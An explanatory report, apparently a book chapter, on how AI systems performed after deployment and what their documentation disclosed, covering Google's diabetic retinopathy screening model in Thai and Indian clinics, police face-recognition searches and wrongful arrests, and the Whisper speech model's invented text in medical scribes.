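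## An eye-screening model in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can blind people if it isn't caught early. To screen for it, a nurse photographs the back of the eye, and a trained reader looks for signs such as blocked or leaking vessels. Thailand is short of readers. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) count 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. The health ministry began a national programme in 2013 and aimed to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients, but by 2019 it had never screened half of them in a year.

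Google built a model to grade the photographs. Its researchers published their tests in medical journals, so the gap between testing and use is easier to trace than it was for Epic's sepsis alarm, which outsiders knew little about.

### Accuracy on readable photographs

The model, later named ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), was trained on more than 130,000 photographs, most from the EyePACS dataset and the rest from Indian hospitals. In its first published tests, in 2016, it found 97.5% of the cases that needed referral in one set of American photographs and 96.1% in a French set, with specificities of 93.4% and 93.9%. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) list these results beside the later ones in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*.

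*Reproduction study using public data* explains that ophthalmologists had also graded the 2016 photographs for quality. A photograph is *ungradable* if it is too dark or out of focus for anyone to tell reliably whether the eye is diseased. Such photographs are common in ordinary screening. According to the same paper, only about 75% of the EyePACS images in one public release are gradable.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then tested the model on photographs from Thailand's own programme, covering 7,517 patients and many makes of camera. For disease of at least moderate severity, the model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with about 74% and 98% for the nurses, technicians and doctors who normally graded the photographs. Part of the model's score came from how the researchers checked the grades. A panel of specialists mainly reviewed photographs on which the model and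 the local graders disagreed, and the researchers counted the unreviewed grades as correct. The panel also reviewed a sample of the cases on which the two agreed, and the researchers then estimated that a full review would put the model's sensitivity at 86% and the graders' at 61%.

These figures cover only gradable photographs. The researchers had removed 4,595 of the 29,943 images, or 15%, because the local grader, the model or both classified them as unreadable. They warned that excluding them "may also have inflated algorithm performance" and that the problem needed attention before anyone deployed the model, especially without human readers.

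### What happened in the clinics

Google first observed the model in use at eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses who did the screening (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). During that time, a separate study measured the model's accuracy on patients who had agreed to take part.

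Before the clinics had the model, nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for answers. In principle, the model could grade a photograph in under ten minutes. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge its severity. Some looked forward to using the model's result to support their readings when doctors dismissed them.

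The model refused to grade 21% of the images, according to *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024). Google had designed it to reject photographs below a set quality rather than guess, so images it might have graded wrongly got no grade. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) attributes the rejections to poor lighting and the pace of work, with nurses photographing dozens of patients an hour. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, adds that clinics lacked suitable rooms for taking high-quality images. This was a covariate shift, because the disease looked the same as before but the photographs were worse.

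At first, the study's rules sent every patient with an ungradable photograph to an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected a photograph in which they could see no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing it. The model ran on remote servers, so a slow connection delayed the whole queue. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours, although people had been queuing since six in the morning.

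During the study, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients the journey, but specialists, who were scarce, again had to read about a fifth of the images. When the model worked, it helped nurses act on a positive result immediately. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with it.

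### How rejections change the figures

If a model rejects 21% of patients and grades 96% of the others correctly, it correctly grades 76% of all patients (0.79 × 0.96). The effect on patients also depends on who has the disease and on what the clinic does after a rejection.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs referral. It takes one photograph of each person, and the model rejects 21% of the photographs of sick people and 21% of those of healthy people. On the rest, the model has the same 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity as in the 2019 test.

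| | With disease | Without disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Photograph rejected | 21 | 189 | 210 |
| Graded correctly | 77 | 683 | 760 |
| Graded wrongly | 2 | 28 | 30 |

If the clinic refers everyone whose photograph the model rejects, 98 of the 100 sick people and 217 healthy people reach a specialist, and specificity falls from 96% to 76%. Only 31% of the people referred have the disease, compared with 73% of those referred because of a positive grade. If the rejected patients instead go home and never return, the clinic, using the same model with the same published accuracy, finds 77 of the 100 cases, which is little better than the human graders managed on readable photographs in 2019.

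The example is simplified, because the 21% in Thailand was a share of images and each patient has two eyes. If rejections in the two eyes were unrelated, a clinic that referred everyone with a rejected photograph of either eye would refer 38% of patients for that reason (1 − 0.79²). The true share is probably lower, because a dim room spoils both photographs.

Photographs of sick and healthy people are also unlikely to be rejected at equal rates. In the Indian study by Brant and colleagues, the model rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. They suggest that older patients more often have clouded eyes or pupils that do not open fully. Accuracy on accepted photographs therefore describes a somewhat younger group than the one that comes for screening. It also does not indicate how much disease the rejected group has.

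### Later trials

Ruamviboonsuk also led a larger trial in Thailand, published as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022). The trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and was probably the accuracy study that Beede's fieldwork accompanied, although the paper lists nine sites rather than eleven. The model graded photographs of 7,651 patients during their visits, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. For vision-threatening disease, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists.

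The 97% and 91.4% sensitivity figures use different definitions of a case, as in the sepsis studies, so the drop between them overstates how much the model's performance declined. The 2019 study also reported a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 98.2% for severe disease or swelling of the central retina, which is close to the later trial's definition. Sensitivity in the clinics was about the same, within the margin of error. Specificity fell, with the share of healthy people wrongly flagged rising from 1.8% to 4.6%. The comparison is still rough, since the 2019 study scored single images and the trial scored patients.

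In the trial, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred. This total combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so a clinic could not use it to predict how many patients it would refer only because an image was ungradable.

Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accepted the trial's accuracy results but objected that it had not proved the practical benefits. The trial's researchers implied that instant results would make patients more likely to attend their referrals and would free human graders for other work, but they had measured neither. Yuan and Lee also noted that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so specificity might be lower if they served as the second reader. No solutions had been tested for slow internet or for problems with cameras and their operators.

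*Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025) has since provided some evidence on attendance. The study alternated weekly between AI and human grading at a Thai community hospital for 32 weeks. Two of the authors worked at Google, so the AI may have been the same model. The AI referred 201 of 645 patients, a specialist confirmed 129 of those referrals, and 115 of the 129 patients attended. Under human grading, staff referred only 11 patients on the spot, too few for a useful comparison, and eight attended. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports stronger evidence from a trial in Rwanda, where AI-supported screening raised attendance from 39.6% to 51.5% by giving patients their results immediately.

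The best record of the model in routine use comes from southern India, where it had screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant and colleagues, several of them Google employees, randomly sampled 4,537 patients seen at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023, with one photograph each, and had three American ophthalmologists grade every image. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, the model's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers kept only images on which all three ophthalmologists reached a consensus.

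Once again, the figures cover only gradable photographs. The model rejected 20.9% of the sample, almost exactly the same share as in Thailand, even though staff in India took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if none was usable. The ophthalmologists considered only 13.1% ungradable, so they could grade at least 351 of the 947 photographs the model rejected, more than a third.

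The Indian clinics referred every patient with an ungradable photograph, which is partly why Brant and colleagues could report that all the patients known to have severe or proliferative disease were referred. The policy also led to many other referrals. In the sample, 947 photographs required a referral because the model could not grade them, compared with 674 that it graded as moderate disease or worse. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that rejections impose "significant costs on both patients and health care systems". Google had set a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the grades, but Brant and colleagues note that individual institutions could have a different one. A looser threshold would lead to fewer wasted journeys but probably more wrong grades.

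Accuracy on readable photographs held up well in both countries, though specificity fell somewhat in Thailand. The rejection rate was no lower in the Indian sample than in the Thai fieldwork.

### What Google could have told clinics beforehand

The problem in the Thai clinics was mainly that conditions differed from those in testing. The published accuracy was correct for the photographs used to measure it, and accounts of the fieldwork do not describe anyone misreading or ignoring a warning. Google's researchers were present, noticed the problem and published it. But some information was missing, because no earlier test had covered a busy nurse using the model in a dim room.

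Okolo argues that the fieldwork came too late, and that nurses and patients could have pointed out these problems before the model reached the clinics. Beede holds that the study was itself the early stage, carried out under supervision before any wide release. Both are partly right. A visit without the software would have shown the researchers the lighting, the queues and the slow internet. But the nurses had been taking photographs for human readers, who can often interpret a poor image, so they could hardly have predicted how many the model would reject.

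Google could have estimated the rejection rate from old photographs. The 2019 study in effect did this and found that at most 15% of archived Thai images were unreadable to the model. It appeared in April 2019, four months after the trial began screening patients. A clinic manager who read it would have expected many rejections, though fewer than the 21% that the trial recorded.

A useful document for clinics would have reported the rejection rate next to the accuracy, and described the cameras, the lighting and whether staff had widened the patients' pupils. It would also have given sensitivity and specificity with every rejection counted as a referral, since that was the clinics' original rule. Following Mitchell and colleagues' template for model cards, it would have listed live use by nurses as relevant but untested. Regulators did not require testing in live use. The model already had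 the European safety mark that Thailand accepts, and that kind of approval depended mainly on accuracy.

Even a complete document could not have given each clinic its own rejection rate, because the rate depends heavily on who takes the photographs and where. A 2024 study at Temple University in Philadelphia, described in The Hospitalist, compared retinal photographs from nine primary care practices and two eye clinics. According to MDedge, 42.5% of the photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from the eye clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall.

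## Face recognition in police work

Google's eye-screening model rejected photographs that it could not grade reliably. Some police forces instead set up their face-search software to list possible suspects for almost any photograph. Officers then have to judge whether anyone on the list is the right person. Manuals and police policies commonly warn that a match is only a lead and that an arrest requires other evidence. American police have nevertheless jailed people for months on little more than a match.

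### How a face search works

A search starts with a *probe*, a photograph of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software compares the probe with a *gallery* of photographs of known people, usually mugshots. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains the steps in its service card (its version of a model card) for Rekognition, its face-matching product. The software finds the face in the probe, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a *face vector*. It then compares this vector with the vector of every face in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 100.

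The customer, not Rekognition, decides whether two photographs show the same person, by setting a threshold, looking at the photographs, or both. With a threshold, the software reports every face that scores above it, and there may be none. With a ranked list, it shows a fixed number of the highest-scoring faces. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that some lists leave out faces below a minimum score, while others show the top candidates however low they score. A list of five with no minimum score contains five people even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. If the culprit is in the gallery, at least four of the five are innocent, assuming each person appears only once.

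The similarity score is easily misread as the probability that a match is correct, just as a sepsis score of 60 can be misread as a 60% risk of sepsis. Route Fifty (2017), a trade publication for local government, wrote that Rekognition let police identify alleged criminals "with no less than 80 percent accuracy", and iTnews' *Amazon's face ID tool mismatched members of Congress to mugshots* used almost the same words. Both mistook a similarity threshold for an accuracy figure. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* adds to the confusion by calling the score "a statistical measure of how likely" two faces are to belong to one person, though it also warns that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. The probability that a match is correct also depends on how often the people in the probe images are in the gallery. This share is the equivalent of prevalence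 in medicine, and it differs between police forces.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, ran the best-known test of Rekognition, at a cost of $12.33. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU built a gallery from 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to people in the gallery.

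The software made 535 × 25,000 = 13,375,000 comparisons, so its error rate per comparison was 28 / 13,375,000, or about two per million. Its error rate per member searched was 28 / 535, or one in 19. Developers usually report errors the first way, as the chance that two photographs of different people produce a match. The chance that a search of this gallery returns the wrong person matters more to a detective and to whoever is matched. All 28 matches scored at least 80 and none was right, so the PPV was zero.

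Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. The numbers are small, but government tests in 2019 showed a similar pattern. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that some software in those tests misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men.

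Amazon objected to the test's 80% threshold. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying individuals, and that Amazon advised police customers to use at least 95%. In *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy* (2018), Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, recommended 99% for police work, with the match as only one input among others. Amazon also repeated the test with a gallery 30 times as large and a threshold of 99%, and got no false matches.

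If Amazon searched for all 535 members again, it made about 400 million comparisons. It found no errors, which suggests that the true error rate is below about one in 130 million. At that rate, a police force with 300,000 mugshots and equally good probe photos could expect at most one false match in about 450 searches. An outside test is consistent with this. Comparitech, a consumer-technology site, searched for 1,959 American and British politicians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. It found 12 people misidentified at 90% or above and none at 95%.

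But a test like this can show only the benefit of a high threshold, because the members of Congress presumably had no photographs in the gallery to match. In police work, a high threshold can also hide correct matches. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Route Fifty that raising the threshold to between 95% and 99% starts to produce more missed matches. Gizmodo described a slide from a sheriff's office that used Rekognition, which showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%. A 99% threshold would have hidden it. The test also used official portraits, which are much clearer than most security footage.

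The ACLU replied that 80% was the software's only default, and that Amazon made no effort to ask customers what they wanted it for. It also pointed out that Amazon's website showed an 80% threshold for "Face-Based User Verification". This is a good answer to Amazon's argument that 80% is suitable for photos of hot dogs but not for identifying people, since verifying a user means identifying an individual.

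### Why a bigger gallery produces more errors

Let *f* be the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* the number of people in the gallery. A search for somebody who isn't in the gallery produces *f* × *N* false matches on average, and

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The table applies the ACLU's rate of 2.1 per million to three galleries. The middle gallery is the same size as the mugshot collection that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, loaded into Rekognition, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*.

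| People in the gallery | False matches per search | Searches with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (the ACLU's test) | 0.05 | 5% |
| 300,000 (Washington County) | 0.63 | 47% |
| 750,000 (Amazon's rerun) | 1.6 | 79% |

The software and the threshold are the same in every row. A police force that read the ACLU's result as "wrong about 5% of the time" would badly misjudge how often its own searches go wrong. The formula treats every comparison as independent, but some faces resemble many others, so real errors probably cluster. Fewer searches would then go wrong than the last column indicates, but those that did would return several wrong people.

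The effect on the PPV can be large. Suppose Washington County ran 100 searches at the default threshold, the culprit was in the gallery in 40 of them, and the software found the culprit every time. It would return 40 correct matches and about 63 false ones, so fewer than four in ten matches would be correct.

In the October 2024 version of its service card, AWS warns that larger collections carry a higher risk of lookalikes, but the card's accuracy figures are still based on pairs of photographs. In an outside laboratory's test at a threshold of 95, the lowest specificity (which AWS calls the *true non-match rate*) in any of six demographic groups was 99.99988%, or 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. At that rate, 30% of searches in a gallery of 300,000 would return at least one wrong person.

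Relying on that 30% would also be unwise. Comparitech used the same threshold and found no false matches in at least 49 million comparisons, where a rate of 1.2 per million would have produced about 59. The two tests used different photographs and probably different versions of the software, and the laboratory may have paired people who looked more alike. AWS describes its test images as well lit and sharp with nothing covering the face, and tells customers to run further tests on their own.

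### Amazon's changing advice

Amazon gave at least four different thresholds. Rekognition came with a default of 80%. According to POGO, a post on Amazon's blog that was written with a police client used 85% in an example about finding persons of interest. On the day the ACLU published its test, Amazon's spokesperson said the threshold should be at least 95%, and Wood's post raised this to 99%. Wood wrote that the company would "continue to recommend" 99% for law enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% in its own police example.

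Amazon used the same defence a few months later against researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had found that Rekognition made more errors when classifying women with darker skin. The company said police should use a 99% confidence threshold, "as documented". Gizmodo then asked the Washington County sheriff's office, the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed this advice. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," its spokesperson replied. The software gave investigators the five closest faces, however low they scored, and a person familiar with the system said the score did not affect any decision.

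The sheriff's office had a reasonable defence. It said it had never regarded the results as matches, that people made every identification, and that its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. Patrick Grother, who ran the US government's tests of face recognition, thought the default threshold had been wrong for the search of Congress. But he told Route Fifty that police can set a threshold "pretty much of zero" if investigators have time to check each candidate. His example was the 2018 newspaper shooting in Annapolis, Maryland, where the suspect would not give a name and officials identified him through the state's database. In his view, a high threshold matters most when there are too many searches for the staff to check.

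Amazon had helped the county design the five-face display. Wood defended it on Twitter, saying that people reviewed every lead, and another spokesman praised the office's willingness to accept lower scores in return for more leads. Amazon told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99% threshold were not using the product irresponsibly. It then published guidelines that again required 99% whenever police used face recognition for identification.

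Several documentation failures occurred together here. Before July 2018, a police customer would have had trouble finding the 99% recommendation, if it existed, behind a default of 80% and an example of 85%, so the information was in effect missing. After July the county knew of the advice, or could have, and still used no threshold. It is hard to call this disregard, because Amazon had helped to build the exception and then defended it in public. Amazon's documentation also allowed lower thresholds where a larger set of candidates was useful, such as in searches for missing people, though the county used the software in cases from theft to homicide. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County called the documentation "very lacking or wrong". Amazon bore the larger share of the fault. Gizmodo knew of no evidence that the county had abused the software.

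AWS's service card now states that the company has a moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations, but police have other suppliers. Clearview AI, one of the largest, has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its software, according to The Washington Post.

### "Only a lead"

Thresholds matter less if officers treat every result as a tip that they still have to check, and police forces and vendors rely heavily on this argument. To test it, The Washington Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 of these had too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people the software picked out, even though police had no independent evidence connecting them to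 the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

The finding is about departments rather than arrests, so it doesn't show how often officers skipped the checks. The 23 departments also may not be typical, since few keep such records. Still, it shows that officers often don't follow the written warning. One police report called an unchecked result a "100% match", and another claimed that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief. Those phrases suggest that some officers misunderstood what a match is, regardless of what their policy said.

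Police went against clear documentation in the case of Christopher Gatlin. Two men had beaten a security guard at a train station near St. Louis, and a detective used face recognition to search a local mugshot database for one of them. The detective used a blurred still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The program's manual stated that an image "needs to be high quality" for accurate results, and the city's policy called the results "nonscientific" and warned officers not to base any decision on them alone. The guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, first pointed to another man's photograph, then chose Gatlin's after prompting from a detective. Police had no other evidence. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

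On those facts, the police disregarded two warnings, one about the image and one about the decision. It is less clear whether the lead detective had read them beforehand. When asked in court whether he considered this a reliable way to identify a suspect, he answered, "I do not." St. Louis County police told the Post that they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review cases in which face recognition contributes to an arrest.

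Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that nobody has independently tested the software in the way police usually use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. Even a perfect manual would therefore have lacked independent accuracy figures for ordinary police use. Laboratory accuracy on clear photographs is close to perfect, but it doesn't measure the effect of poor images or the officer's choice.

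### Counting the wrongful arrests

The Post counted eight wrongful arrests by January 2025. By the spring of 2026 Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, had listed 14. The ACLU counts only arrests that followed an erroneous match, so it leaves out Jason Vernau, whom the Post included. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque at a Miami bank on the day of a fraud. The bank gave police the wrong video clip, and the software identified him correctly.

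Two more cases have since received attention. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man it calls "Nick", whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office wrongly pursued. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, accused of cheque fraud. Neither case is on the ACLU's list, so there are at least 16 publicly known cases, or 17 with Vernau.

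The real number is probably higher. Most departments don't have to report their use of face recognition, and the Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. A wrongly accused person who pleads guilty is also unlikely to appear in any count. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2024) said that people charged based on a face search and a line-up "often face significant pressure to plead guilty". These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows the total number of searches or arrests.

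The ACLU's fourteenth case shows how a warning can fail to reach the person who needs it. A thief had withdrawn money from banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator emailed the thief's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, so they could hardly treat the name as a computer's lead. Williams spent six months in jail, although all three forces could still have checked whether she had been in Maryland.

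### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Several people also handled the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises her legal complaint. A woman had used a fake identity card in a series of bank thefts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. A police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the picture on the card through face-recognition software, which returned a photograph of Lipps from social media as a potential lead. A detective in Fargo then requested a warrant. The complaint doesn't accuse that detective of using the software.

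Officers arrested Lipps at home in July 2025. She says she had never been to North Dakota, and the complaint describes differences in build, features and tattoos between her and the woman on the banks' cameras. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. She was then taken to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her bank records placed her in Tennessee, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. The probation matter may account for some of her six months in jail, but the Fargo warrant led to the arrest.

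The choice of probe image has received too little attention. A face search can at best identify the person in the photograph, and the photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. Even with a correct match, investigators would still have needed to show that the woman on camera was the person pictured on the card, and the software could not help with that unless somebody also ran a search on an image from the footage.

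Lipps sued the city of Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The complaint alleges that the police knew a match should never be the sole basis for charging someone, and that the department failed to train and supervise its officers. If a court agrees, the police will have disregarded a limit they knew about. According to Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, the police at first denied any wrongdoing. In March the then chief admitted errors in the investigation and apologised to the community, but did not apologise to Lipps, citing the continuing inquiry. The city declined to comment on the suit. In November *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a post by the face-recognition software company CaraComp, described the suit as under way and the police as denying wrongdoing.

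### Why a line-up may not count as a check

Most of the warnings tell officers to find corroboration, and an officer may believe a witness has provided it. The usual method is a photo line-up, in which police show a witness the suspect's picture among several *fillers*, pictures of people known to be innocent. Yu and Wessler argue that the face search contaminates this test. By their count, contaminated line-ups have contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests.

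A line-up is informative because an innocent suspect should stand out no more than the fillers do. In a line-up of six, a witness who is guessing picks the innocent suspect about one time in six. But a face search chooses the suspect because he looks like the culprit. It may have picked the closest of hundreds of thousands of faces, while the police chose the fillers from a much smaller set or from a rough description. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell the two apart, so witnesses will of course pick him.

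Bayes' rule shows how much this can weaken the evidence. The odds that the suspect is guilty after the line-up equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(witness picks suspect | guilty) / P(witness picks suspect | innocent)

Suppose a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, which is odds of 1 to 4, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, they are 6 times as likely to pick a guilty one, and a positive identification raises the chance of guilt to 60%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, they are only 1.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect, and the chance of guilt rises to only 23%. These percentages are invented, and no study of real cases supplies the true ones. Even if the witness in the second case were honest and careful and the police ran the line-up correctly,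 the identification would add very little.

The same objection applies when an officer compares the photographs. Police in Maryland thought that Kimberlee Williams resembled the thief, but resemblance was the reason the search had returned her picture. Training may not prevent this mistake. In Michigan, a trained state examiner went through hundreds of candidates from a search and chose Robert Williams as the man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop. The examiner later described in a deposition how well Williams's lips, cheeks and facial hair matched. Detroit police then showed a line-up to a shop employee who, according to BridgeDetroit, had seen the theft only on video. The employee also picked Williams. The police now had a match, an expert's opinion and an identification, but all three depended on his resemblance to the man in the same footage. Michigan's state police declined to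 discuss the error but said that they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead.

A warning that a match is "only a lead" is therefore too vague, even for officers who obey it. It needs to define independent evidence as something other than resemblance, such as a phone record, a fingerprint, or proof that the person was in the right state. Such checks would have cleared many of the people on the ACLU's list. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. These checks can also support a correct match. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined face recognition with phone location data and social media posts, and the inquiry produced more than 1,200 convictions.

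Some officials think the warnings are too strict. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made at least four arrests without independent corroboration, the Post found, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods". But in November 2026, a federal judge ruled in Osorio's suit against a Florence detective that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to grant the detective immunity. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether the detective is liable. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

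### Detroit's rules

Detroit has tried both a warning and a stricter rule. Its police bought face-recognition software from DataWorks Plus in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The civilian board that oversees the department approved the first policy in 2019. According to BridgeDetroit, officers could use the software only for violent crimes and home invasions, an analyst and a supervisor had to approve each match, and a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest. Officers could lose their jobs for misconduct. In February 2023 Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the photograph was not visibly pregnant.

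That August, the police chief announced that officers would need evidence from outside the technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. The city went further in 2024, when it paid $300,000 to settle the lawsuit over Robert Williams's arrest. Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) reports that officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They may not even hold a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. This rule directly addresses the contamination problem, and Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

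Searches then became rare. The department made 115 requests in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is 91% below that for 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the rules it adopted in August 2024. They can't explain the whole fall, because they covered only the last months of 2024 and the total for that year was already low. The chief's announcement in 2023 and the publicity around the lawsuits may have contributed. The settlement plausibly mattered, though, because a search is much less useful to a detective who can't take the result straight to a witness.

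Detroit also publishes its searches, which few departments do. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the first days of January listed no searches that the department judged to have violated its policy. The ACLU's list contains no wrongful arrest by Detroit police after Woodruff's. The absence of later cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules work, because only three cases were known from the preceding years.

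The change may have lost the police some useful leads. About 60% of the requests in 2020 produced a possible match, or roughly 69 leads, whereas the nine searches in 2025 produced one. The department still considers the software useful for finding suspects, and the state police argue that a ban would leave examiners comparing images by hand and put the public at greater risk. An ACLU lawyer who welcomed the fall in searches told BridgeDetroit that the number should be zero. Judging between these views requires knowing how many of the earlier leads were right, but the department keeps no figures on how many led to an arrest or a conviction. The settlement required it to audit its cases from 2017 to 2023 and to tell a prosecutor about any arrest made without independent evidence. The department confirmed in 2026 that the audit was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of the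 findings.

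## A speech-to-text model in medical note-taking

Police officers who misused face searches often had the warning in their own department's policy. When a hospital buys note-taking software, the warning may instead be in another company's documentation, because the seller may have built the software on that company's model. Such software, often called an *ambient scribe*, records a consultation, transcribes it and summarises the transcript as a draft medical note. Some scribes rely on Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI has offered for free since 2022. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in high-risk domains and discloses that it sometimes produces sentences nobody spoke.

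### What OpenAI claimed and what it advised

In *Introducing Whisper* (2022), OpenAI wrote that its Whisper model "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition". OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Across many kinds of recordings, Whisper made half as many errors as models specialised for LibriSpeech, a standard test set, though those models did better on LibriSpeech itself. The abstract of the technical paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), repeats the comparison with humans but doesn't limit it to English.

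Researchers usually measure transcription errors by *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. An invented sentence counts only as extra words. Suppose clips average 14 words, and the model adds 20 invented words to 1.2% of the clips. That adds 0.012 × 20 / 14, or 1.7 percentage points, to the word error rate, the same as getting one word in 60 slightly wrong. A model could therefore come close to human transcribers on this measure while making a kind of error that humans rarely make.

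The model card is more cautious than the launch post. OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* card, which covers a later version of the largest model, lists AI researchers as the main intended users. It warns that the output may include "texts that are not actually spoken", perhaps because the model tries to predict the next word as well as transcribe the sound. OpenAI "strongly" recommends that users test the model in their own context before deploying it. It also recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccuracy can seriously affect outcomes.

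OpenAI's disclosure about invented text predates the later criticism, since The Decoder's *Whisper* mentioned it in coverage of the launch. However, the copies of the card on Hugging Face are only partly OpenAI's work. According to a note in an earlier copy, *Whisper*, Hugging Face's staff wrote part of it and copied other parts from the original.

The card includes no rate for invented text and no statement on whether medical notes count as a high-risk use. The more natural reading is that the recommendation covers them, because doctors choose treatments partly based on notes, though the seller of a scribe could argue that a note is only a record.

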